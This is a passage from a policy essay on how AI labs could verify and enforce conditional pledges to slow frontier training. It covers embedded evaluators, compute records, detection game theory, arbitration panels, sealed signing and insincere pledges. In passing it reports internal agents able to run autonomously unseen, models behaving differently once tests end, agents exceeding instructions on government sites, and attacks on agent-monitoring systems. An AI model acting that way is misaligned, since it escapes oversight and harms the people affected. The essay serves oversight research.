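Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment on pace, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about it and talk to employees, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

An ordinary pre-release check reveals much less. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own during 10 business days of access to the model. This kind of check could not have revealed a second, larger model in training.

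On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in certain categories, such as customer data and the design of its models. METR may publicly criticise a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

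OpenAI's version is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI, with limits on what it can see, investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception.

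NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the pilot falls short of the promise. For a pledge on pace, what the evaluators review matters as much as the access they get. Apollo Research and Transluce could finish their work without checking how fast OpenAI was training new models.

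METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that METR ran between 16 February and 16 March 2026, in which Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave the outside group access to their most capable internal models. The companies also shared unpublished information about how they used models internally. One conclusion, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that agents inside the companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start running on their own without any human knowing.

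The pilot is a useful precedent for a pledge because four rivals gave the same outsider access in the same month, and none had to show its secrets to the other three. But a company could comply for a month and start a forbidden training run the day after the evaluators left, so a pledge would need evaluators to stay for as long as the restraint lasts.

Evaluators would also have to get similar access at each company. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. If company A gives evaluators free access to its offices while company B shows them only selected test results, A has little assurance about B, and B can cheat more easily. The drafters could set a minimum level of access for every company, such as all records of computing use and the right to interview any employee.

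### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's review of AI research at Anthropic is the best public evidence of what deep access can establish. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They saw internal figures on both main stages of training, the computing power used for each, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. But they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models, as Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

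METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. Using Anthropic's capability index, METR put the multiple at 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8), but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

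If a pledge had limited the speed-up to 1.5, even 11 weeks of access might not have settled whether Anthropic was complying. More access would have helped only partly, since METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. It should be easier to check whether a company started a large training run in a given month, because its records would show whether it had.

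METR's work also shows that outside reviewers will contradict the companies they review. In May, METR (2026) found that a February risk report from Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

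A rival reading the main assessment would have to take much of it on trust. METR quotes Anthropic as saying its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The details that would best convince OpenAI that a speed-up was real would often also help OpenAI achieve the same speed-up. Evaluators checking a pledge could avoid this problem by telling the other signatories only whether the company had complied, but the signatories would then need to trust the evaluators a great deal.

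Evaluators also have to withstand deception. After METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not have been robust to a developer trying to game the review. That is a serious weakness in checking a pledge, because a company that lies is the most important one to catch. The records may also be unreliable. In separate three-week exercises in 2026, METR staff attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal AI agents and found new vulnerabilities in both.

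An evaluator that works for several rivals holds secrets from each of them. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for accessing public AI models in March, and in May tried to reach internal data through a part of its systems that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near misses.

### Computing records and hardware checks

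A company that rents its chips leaves a record with its cloud provider, which knows how many chips the company used and for how long. This gives an upper limit on the size of any training run:

operations ≤ number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds.

For example, 20,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second could do at most 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. If the provider reports only 10,000 such chips, the company cannot have used more than half that many operations for training on them. But a high figure is only weak evidence of a large training run, because the company may have used the chips to serve customers.

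Suppliers may also be competitors. Google designs its own AI chips and rents computing power to Anthropic, so under this method it would report on a rival while holding the records of its own computing use. An outside auditor could collect the figures from every supplier and tell signatories only whether any company had exceeded the agreed limit.

Scher and colleagues propose a much stricter scheme, run by governments, to stop the development of superintelligence. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10²². Authorities would locate existing chips and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep AI chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s outside a monitored facility. If each H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run can use half of that, 16 of them would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

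A pledge between companies could tolerate many more unmonitored chips, because signatories would only have to detect training runs near the frontier. On the same assumptions, a company would need about 26,000 H100s to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Hiding that many would be difficult, since suppliers, builders and electricity companies would all know something about the project. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need only about 2,600, and as algorithms improve, runs of that size will produce more capable models.

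Hardware checks could also show what known chips are doing. Scher and colleagues want the chips fitted with tamper-resistant devices that can distinguish training a model from running one, and want inspectors to have continuous physical access until such devices exist. Reinforcement learning may blur the distinction, because a model being trained this way spends much of its time producing answers, as it would for customers. The training methods that now contribute most to progress could therefore be among the hardest to recognise.

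### Tests of each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic came close to an agreement to test each other's models, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Earlier in 2026, the companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to look for vulnerabilities and dangers in each other's models, according to a summary by the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Under the reported terms, each company would have had access to the other's commercial models through an API, the connection that customers' software uses, and would have promised not to keep the other's data. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, reports that the deal reached the contracts stage and then fell through.

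The reported terms excluded unreleased models, so the companies could not have used the agreement to verify a pause in training. Each would have tested products it could already buy. But a rival has the skill to find faults and a strong motive to look for them, so the tests might still have helped check a pledge about safeguards on released models.

Even thorough testing can mislead, because a model capable of deception may behave well when it recognises a test and differently afterwards, as Apollo Research (2026) warns. Reading the model's reasoning is one of the main ways to notice this, but companies may not want to show that reasoning to a competitor, who could use it to train its own models. A shared outside tester could read the reasoning without passing it on.

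### Whistleblowers

A company can keep evaluators away from a secret project, but the people working on it know about it. Suppose 50 employees know of a breach, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in any three-month period. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it in that period is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. If only 10 employees know, the chance falls to 10%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company planning to cheat would keep the group small. It could do this more easily as AI agents take over more of the work.

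A pledge could require signatories to tell employees about the restraint, let them report breaches despite their confidentiality agreements, and ban retaliation. Embedded evaluators would be well placed to receive reports, because employees could speak to them without contacting a rival or a journalist, and the evaluators could check the claim against company records before anyone made a public accusation. The reporting channel should accept only evidence about the pledge, or it could become a way to leak research.

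### How much detection is enough

A pledge can hold even if its checks miss most breaches. Suppose the companies in the three-company example face the same choice again each period, such as every three months. Each gets 6 per period while all hold back. If A secretly races, it gets 9. If the others catch it, all three race from the next period on and each get 3 per period.

Let *d* be the weight A gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's, and let *q* be the chance of catching a breach in a given period.

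- By cheating for one period, A gains 9 − 6 = 3.
- If caught, A loses 6 − 3 = 3 in every later period. That loss is worth 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3*d*/(1 − *d*) today.
- Holding back therefore pays when *q* × 3*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 3, which simplifies to *q* ≥ (1 − *d*)/*d*.

If *d* is 0.8, the checks need to catch a breach only 25% of the time. A company that cheated for four periods would then have a 32% chance of going undetected, but the loss it risks is large enough to deter it. If *d* is 0.9, a detection rate of 11% is enough. If *d* is 0.5, the checks must catch every breach, and if it is lower, even perfect checks would not deter cheating.

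Several weak methods can together catch 25% of breaches. If evaluators catch 20%, supplier reports 10% and whistleblowers 10%, and their failures are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 35%. The failures might not be independent, because a project in a secret data centre with a tiny staff could escape all three.

The example also assumes that A loses its advantage once caught. Suppose A has instead gained a lasting lead and gets 5 per period in the race that follows. It then loses only 1 per period by being caught, and at *d* = 0.8 the checks must catch 75% of breaches. If A's lead is large enough to give it 6 or more, it loses nothing by being caught. Signatories therefore need to detect a breach before the cheater can benefit from the new model, which makes monthly reports much more useful than a thorough annual review.

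### False alarms

Checks can also accuse a company that has kept its promise. A busy data centre might be serving a sudden rush of customers, and an employee might mistake an old training run for a new one. If such a mistake ends the pledge, compliance becomes less attractive. Let *f* be the chance per period that this happens when everyone complies, and let *q* now be the total chance that the pledge ends in a period when A cheats. Holding back pays when

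3 ≤ *d*(*q* − *f*) × 3/(1 − *d*(1 − *f*)),

which simplifies to

*q* ≥ (1 − *d*)/*d* + 2*f*.

Each additional percentage point of false alarms thus requires two more percentage points of detection. A company has less reason to comply if it might be punished even when it does, and it has less to gain from protecting a pledge that could end by mistake.

Suppose a check flags 40% of breaches but also flags 5% of compliant companies in each period. If all three companies comply, it wrongly flags at least one of them in 14% of periods, or about one in seven. If any flag ends the pledge and *d* is 0.8, *q* must be at least 54% to deter cheating. But when A cheats, the chance that the check flags any of the three is only 46%, so A gains by cheating. Most flags would also be wrong if breaches were rare. If a company cheats in 5% of periods, only about 30% of the flags against it are correct.

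Inspecting each flagged company before finding against it changes this result. Suppose inspections confirm 90% of the real breaches flagged and wrongly confirm 2% of false alarms. The chance of catching a breach falls slightly, from 40% to 36%, but the chance of wrongly finding against a compliant company falls from 5% to 0.1%. The required *q* drops to about 26%, so holding back is worthwhile again, and about 95% of findings against companies are correct.

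Drafters should set a low standard of proof for an inspection and a high one for a penalty. An unexplained jump in computing use might be enough for evaluators to demand records within a week, while a finding of breach might require clear evidence of a forbidden run. To prevent a cheater from deleting the evidence, the pledge could list the records each company must keep and treat failure to produce them as a breach in itself.

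## Who holds the pledges and rules on breaches

Evaluators can report a suspicious training run, but someone has to decide whether it broke the pledge. The companies also need somewhere to leave their signatures until enough rivals have signed. A custodian can do up to four jobs:

| Job | How a biased or careless custodian could do harm | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep signed pledges sealed | Tell one company that another is willing to slow down | A law firm or similar body with no stake in AI |
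| Declare the pledge active | Announce a false result | The same body |
| Hold deposits | Release money to the wrong company, or refuse to release it | A bank |
| Rule on breaches | Excuse a cheater or punish a company that complied | An independent panel |

The same body can safely do the first two jobs. Whichever body opens the signed pledges has all the information needed to work out which ones take effect, and the striking-out rule described earlier leaves it no room for judgement.

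The bank should pay out only on a written ruling from the panel. Neither the bank nor the panel should have any claim on the money, because a panel that kept forfeited deposits would earn more by finding more breaches.

Ruling on breaches takes judgement. For example, the panel might have to decide whether a long test of a new algorithm counts as training a model. The panel should not gather the evidence itself, because it would then be judging its own work, and employees might say less to someone who can penalise their employer. This slows rulings, because the panel has to learn each case from the evaluators' reports. The restraint in the sample pledge lasts only 90 days, and a ruling after six months would be of little use, so the drafters could give the panel 14 days to rule.

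### Sealed signing

When a company announces that it is willing to sign, its investors learn that it might delay its next model and its rivals can exploit the information, even if no pledge follows. In the earlier example with a quorum of two, company C does best to refuse if it knows that A and B would go ahead without it. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for another to announce first.

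Sealed signing solves this problem, because no company has to reveal that it is willing to slow down before its rivals are. A round of signing could work like this:

1. The companies agree on the restraint, the kinds of condition they will allow and the rule for deciding whose pledges take effect. Nobody has to say yet whether it will sign.
2. The custodian sets a deadline, perhaps once every three months. Every company sends a sealed reply by then, even if it is refusing, so sending a reply reveals nothing.
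3. Each reply contains either a refusal or a signed pledge with its condition, such as "three months, if pledges also bind B and C". No company can withdraw its reply after the deadline.
4. The custodian opens the replies in private and applies the rule.
5. If any pledges take effect, the custodian publishes those pledges and no others. If none do, it announces only that the round has failed, and destroys the replies.

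Suppose the pledge takes effect only if companies A, B and C all sign, and A signs but the round fails. A then knows that at least one of the others refused, but not which. If A had thought B and C each had a 50% chance of signing, independently of each other, it should now think there is a 67% chance that B refused, and the same for C. A company that refused learns nothing about the others, because its own refusal was enough to make the round fail. With only two companies, one that signs can tell from a failed round that the other refused.

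Sealing pledges also makes them easier to sign, because a company has to explain its pledge to investors only if the pledge takes effect, and its rivals then have to do the same.

By late 2026 the companies had less to keep secret. Leaders of the four biggest had endorsed a slower pace, and Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI would slow down, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). But a sealed reply would also state how long a delay a company would accept and whose signatures it would insist on, which rivals can't learn from a general endorsement.

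The companies would still have to trust the custodian. Pledges become public only if they take effect, so nobody else can check the custodian's report that a round failed. A dishonest custodian could therefore report a failure even though everyone had signed. A second body could check the result, but it could also leak the replies. Secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method, would instead let the companies' computers jointly work out the result without revealing any company's reply.

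### Candidates for the job

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, would know more about the companies than any other candidate. It took no payment for its 2026 review of Anthropic, but each company decides whether to let METR in, so METR could lose its access by ruling against one of them. This dependence has not stopped METR from publicly contradicting Anthropic more than once. Still, forfeiting a deposit would hurt a company much more than a critical review does, so companies would put more pressure on METR if it could rule on deposits.

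Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023) lists safety research, standards and best practices among its aims. According to Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group*, members must develop and deploy frontier models. So if the Forum's members ruled on a breach by OpenAI, the judges would be OpenAI and its competitors. The advocacy group ARI objects even to developers setting safety standards by themselves, arguing that companies that might benefit from weak oversight should not write their own rules. The Forum could still be a useful place to negotiate the text of a pledge.

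An arbitration panel is a private court. The parties agree in advance to accept its rulings, and ordinary courts will usually enforce them. In a typical dispute, each side picks one arbitrator and those two choose a third. This works badly for a pledge among three companies, A, B and C, because if B and C accuse A and each company picks one arbitrator, the accusers pick two of the three. An outside institution should therefore appoint the whole panel. The arbitrators would have no staff inside the companies, so they would also need evaluators to bring them evidence.

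The fourth candidate is a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA is a private nonprofit that makes and enforces rules, licenses professionals and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Its members fund it through fees, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

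On 14 July 2026, Hassabis proposed such a body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would decide which models count as frontier models and test them for dangerous abilities. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) adds that Hassabis wanted most board members to be independent.

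| Candidate | Who pays | Who appoints its leaders | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Not Anthropic, for the 2026 review | METR itself | Whatever each company agrees to show | Publish its findings |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Member companies | Whatever members share | Recommend good practice |
| Arbitration panel | The signatories | An outside institution, if the pledge says so | Evidence that the parties and evaluators bring | Make rulings that courts can enforce |
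| Hassabis's standards body | Mostly the industry | Not specified, but with an independent majority on the board | Models up to 30 days before release | Test models, and eventually keep them off the US market |

Hassabis also wrote that the body could take on "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". He did not explain who would decide that a slowdown was necessary or what would happen to a company that refused. The body's tests, like other checks before release, would reveal little about training under way.

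### How far the talks had got

Hassabis wanted the US government to set up and oversee the body. Three days after his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in developing (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Stan reports that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

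李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reports that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. The three were already discussing a standards body before Amodei's essay of 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by early 2027.

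The body was provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and certify independent auditors. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) adds that SAFA would turn the companies' earlier voluntary commitments into specific standards. This comes closest to a custodian's work, but the reported plans do not include holding conditional pledges or ruling on whether a company has slowed down.

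In late September, the companies had still not settled who could join SAFA or whether it would test models itself, as a centre in the US Commerce Department already did. 李 reports that Meta and many open-weight developers were not expected to face the first round of assessments. The companies also had not set out any enforcement powers. FINRA can discipline brokers because the law requires most brokerage firms to belong to it, whereas SAFA would have only the powers its members gave it. In an interview for *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that outside testing could become "a checkbox exercise" unless companies had to fix the faults it found.

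Some of the people under discussion would also have conflicts of interest. Beth Barnes, a possible scientific adviser, founded and runs METR, so she would be advising the body that certifies auditors while running an organisation that might need its certificate. Another possible adviser, Paul Christiano, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Most people who know the subject as well as they do have ties to the companies or their evaluators. Both could advise on technical questions, but neither should rule on a breach by OpenAI. The companies had not formally approached everyone on the list, and SAFA does not appear to have launched by early December.

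### The OpenAI dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) links them to the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

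According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired because of how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

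OpenAI, however, said that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not say publicly what information the three had mishandled.

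Either account could be right. A company has good reason to dismiss someone who reveals security weaknesses or a customer's data, and it may be unable to describe the breach without revealing the same information again. But a company that wanted to frighten employees away from an evaluator could give the same explanation. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, and under the arrangements of October 2026, no independent body had the power to find out.

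METR kept its place, since OpenAI named it in November as one of the groups in its embedded assessments. But even a completely independent evaluator can learn much less if employees think they could lose their jobs for talking to it. None of the four candidates would automatically solve this. METR could publish a complaint, but it would be a party to the dispute. The Frontier Model Forum would be judging one of its own members. An arbitration panel or a standards body could examine the evidence in private, but only if OpenAI had agreed beforehand to let it review dismissals.

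### A rule for appointing and removing the panel

The draft below covers the panel that rules on breaches. The numbers are illustrative.

1. An arbitration institution named in the pledge lists ten candidates. None may have worked for a signatory or its evaluators, or owned shares in a signatory, in the past three years, and none may do so for two years after leaving the panel.
2. Each signatory may strike out one name within 14 days. The institution appoints five of the remaining candidates for a single three-year term.
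3. The panel decides by majority and can work with as few as three members. The institution fills any vacancy within 14 days.
4. Only the institution can remove a member, and only for serious misconduct, a hidden conflict of interest or inability to do the work. The panel carries on with its cases while the institution considers a complaint.
5. Each signatory pays its share of the panel's costs for the whole pledge when it signs, and gets no refund.
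6. Before dismissing anyone who has spoken to the evaluators in the past year, a signatory gives the panel its reasons and evidence in confidence. Punishing an employee for sharing information about the pledge through the agreed channel is a breach.

Suppose companies A, B and C have signed, and A is under investigation for a secret training run. A used its one objection before there was a case to influence. It can complain about a panel member, but that doesn't stop the case. It can't cut off the panel's money, and if two members resign under pressure, the other three can still rule. B and C can't replace the panel with one that favours them, because signatories have no vote on removal. Under the sixth rule, A can still suspend an employee's access to sensitive systems while the panel looks at the evidence, so it can stop a real leak.

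Majority voting also makes the panel less likely to miss a breach than a unanimity rule would. Suppose each member has a 10% chance of wrongly siding with A, independently of the others. A majority of the five would then wrongly clear A about 1% of the time. If a finding of breach had to be unanimous, the chance would be 41%, because A would need only one member on its side. The members' errors may not be independent, though, since all five would rely on the same evaluators' report. The panel should therefore be able to order a second inspection by a different evaluator.

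The rule depends heavily on the arbitration institution, which might refuse the job or quit under pressure. The pledge should name a second institution that takes over if the first has not acted within 14 days.

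## Pledges whose conditions the signer expects never to be met

A panel can punish a company for breaking a pledge only if the pledge has taken effect. A company that expects its conditions never to be met can therefore sign a demanding pledge, receive praise for it, and go on training as before.

A conditional pledge is insincere if its signer would rather it never took effect, and signs because it expects that it never will. Two kinds of sincere signer can look the same to outsiders. One company may want a joint delay but think its rivals will probably refuse, and sign in the hope of being wrong. Another may sign in good faith but regret it months later, once it has taken the lead and has more to lose from a delay. At the time of signing, both wanted the pledge to take effect and would have raised the chance of that if they could, whereas an insincere signer would have lowered it.

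### When an insincere signature pays

Let *b* be the reputational gain from signing, *p* the chance that the pledge takes effect, and *c* the net cost of complying if it does, after counting whatever the company gains from its rivals' restraint. A company that dislikes the restraint still signs if

*b* > *p·c*, or equivalently *p* < *b*/*c*.

If *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 4, the company signs whenever *p* is below 12.5%. At a 10% chance of activation, the expected cost is 0.4 and the company has a net gain of 0.1. At 20%, the expected cost is 0.8, so it refuses.

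In the earlier three-company example, *c* is negative because each company gets 6 under joint restraint and only 3 in a race. Each would sign at any *p*, even if nobody praised it. But a company that sees no danger in AI might get 3 from a race and −1 from a joint delay, so its *c* would be 4.

The formula assumes that the signer would comply. If breaking the pledge would leave the signer worse off by only 1 overall, 1 replaces *c*, and the signer joins whenever *p* is below 50%. Weak penalties therefore attract insincere signers as well as cheats.

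Strict conditions also attract them by lowering *p*. Suppose each rival independently has an 80% chance of signing, and there is a 20% chance that anyone develops checks good enough to catch every breach.

| Condition | Chance of activation | Does the reluctant company sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Three named rivals sign | 51% | No |
| Ten rivals sign | 11% | Yes |
| Three named rivals sign and perfect checks exist | 10% | Yes |

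Sincere companies also have reasons to set demanding conditions, since a signatory whose rival cheats ends up worse off than in an open race. Anthropic's insistence in June on verification systems that did not yet exist is therefore consistent with either a sincere pledge or one the company expected never to have to carry out.

Insincere signers can also miscalculate. Suppose A, B and C all dislike the restraint, and each requires the other two to sign. A gains from signing only if the chance that both B and C sign is below 12.5%, and the same goes for the others. In one stable pattern, each signs about 35% of the time, so about 4% of the time all three sign and a pledge that nobody wanted takes effect. They would presumably agree to cancel it.

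The sealed signing described earlier removes most of the incentive to sign insincerely, because nobody learns who signed if the round fails. An insincere signer gets *b* only if the pledge takes effect, when it must also incur *c*, so its expected gain is *p*(*b* − *c*), which is negative here. It could still tell reporters that it had signed, but a company that had refused could make the same claim. Sealing does not affect praise for public statements of willingness, which is the only kind of praise AI companies had earned by December 2026.

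### The European Union's 30% offer

In March 2007 the European Council, made up of the leaders of the EU's member states, promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 20% below their 1990 level by 2020, whatever anyone else did. It would raise the cut to 30% if other developed countries committed to comparable cuts and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. In January 2009 the European Commission quantified these conditions. Developed countries as a group would have to cut emissions by 30%, and developing countries would have to hold theirs 15–30% below the level otherwise expected in 2020.

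At the Copenhagen summit that December, governments settled for an accord under which each country chose its own target. The United States offered to cut its emissions to 17% below their 2005 level, only about 4% below their 1990 level. The EU decided that others had not met its condition. It kept the 30% offer open for several more years but never adopted that target.

On the sceptical reading, European leaders got credit for a 30% emissions cut while planning for 20%. The Commission estimated in 2010 that going from 20% to 30% would cost an extra €33 billion a year by 2020. If there was a 10% chance that the conditions would be met, the offer's expected cost was €3.3 billion a year.

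But the EU also wrote the 20% target into law, and its 2009 law on emissions trading set out how the Commission should prepare for a stricter target after an international agreement, which suggests that the EU meant the offer seriously. The offer may have been too small to influence other countries. The extra cut, ten percentage points of the EU's 1990 emissions, came to a little over half a billion tonnes a year, or about 1% of the world total, and the United States and China were unlikely to remake their energy policies for that.

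The reading I find most convincing is that the EU's member governments had different intentions. In July 2010 the British, French and German ministers responsible for climate policy publicly urged the EU to adopt 30% without waiting for others, partly because the recession had made the cut cheaper. Poland resisted. The condition had allowed governments to sign the same text whether or not they wanted 30%. An AI company can be split in the same way, between researchers who want a slowdown and executives who have promised investors growth.

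In 2020, emissions in the EU's 27 current members were about 31% below 1990 levels, partly because of the pandemic. The deeper cut was evidently achievable, though nobody could have counted on that in 2009.

### Signs of sincerity

Outsiders cannot see what a company hopes for, so they have to look for behaviour that would make no sense if the company hoped its condition would not be met.

One such sign is that the signer carries out part of the pledge before the condition is met. If the reluctant company above carried out a quarter of the restraint immediately, it would lose 1 and gain 0.5 in reputation, which would not be worthwhile at any value of *p*. The EU's 20% cut was an example of partial action. The sign is weaker if the company would have done the same thing anyway.

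Spending money or effort to make the condition achievable, for example on ways to verify a slowdown, raises *p*, which an insincere signer wants to keep low. Naming a date stops a company from waiting forever. Stating in advance what would satisfy the condition stops it from dismissing every rival's effort as inadequate, which a vague word like "comparable" would allow. Accepting a penalty, perhaps by leaving a deposit, makes it expensive to back out once rivals have done their part.

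### What the four companies did in autumn 2026

None of the four biggest American developers had signed a conditional pledge, so readers can look for these signs only in the developers' statements and in what they did on their own.

Anthropic put off pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the delay was meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress fell short by January. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to alignment and other safety projects, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic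 delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Lotz lists paused model launches, the embedded evaluators and the 14-day wait among Anthropic's other voluntary steps.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. But EconoTimes notes in *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) that the delay applies only to pretraining. Anthropic could spend the time on reinforcement learning instead.

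Readers on the forum LessWrong argued about this under StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a batch of models and reached a natural gap. Jacob Young replied that if Anthropic used such a public announcement as cover for racing ahead, an insider would expose it. The embedded METR team could answer the question more reliably if Anthropic let it publish the training schedule from before the delay.

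A third commenter, RogerDearnaley, defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. A company might think things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. It could then sincerely ask everyone to slow down and still refuse to stop by itself. A sincere conditional pledger would behave this way, but a company that merely wanted to keep racing could give the same explanation.

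OpenAI stopped training more than once, but each time after something had gone wrong. Its summer pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI also shifted resources to safety (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). On 25 September it announced another pause, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing cases in which its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal government websites. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

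Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, after 11 days. The pause would then have begun around 20 September, several days before OpenAI announced it. On 23 October, Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the company's statement that it had resumed. If that was the first public notice of the restart, a rival that had slowed down to match OpenAI would have held back alone for three weeks.

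According to The Rupture Brief, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". The pause may well have hurt OpenAI competitively, but the company had to repair its security in any case. The pause is therefore weaker evidence that OpenAI would join a slowdown than a delay not prompted by an incident would be.

Pachocki's November proposal of common limits comes closer to a conditional offer, because developers would commit to them jointly. As an example of what would let them go further, he named a successor to the tools that monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. But he gave no starting date, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI主动提议给AI发展“限速”，警告2027年AI或开始自我加速* (2026). The closest he came to a figure for the first limit was saying that he expected "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to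 0.70.

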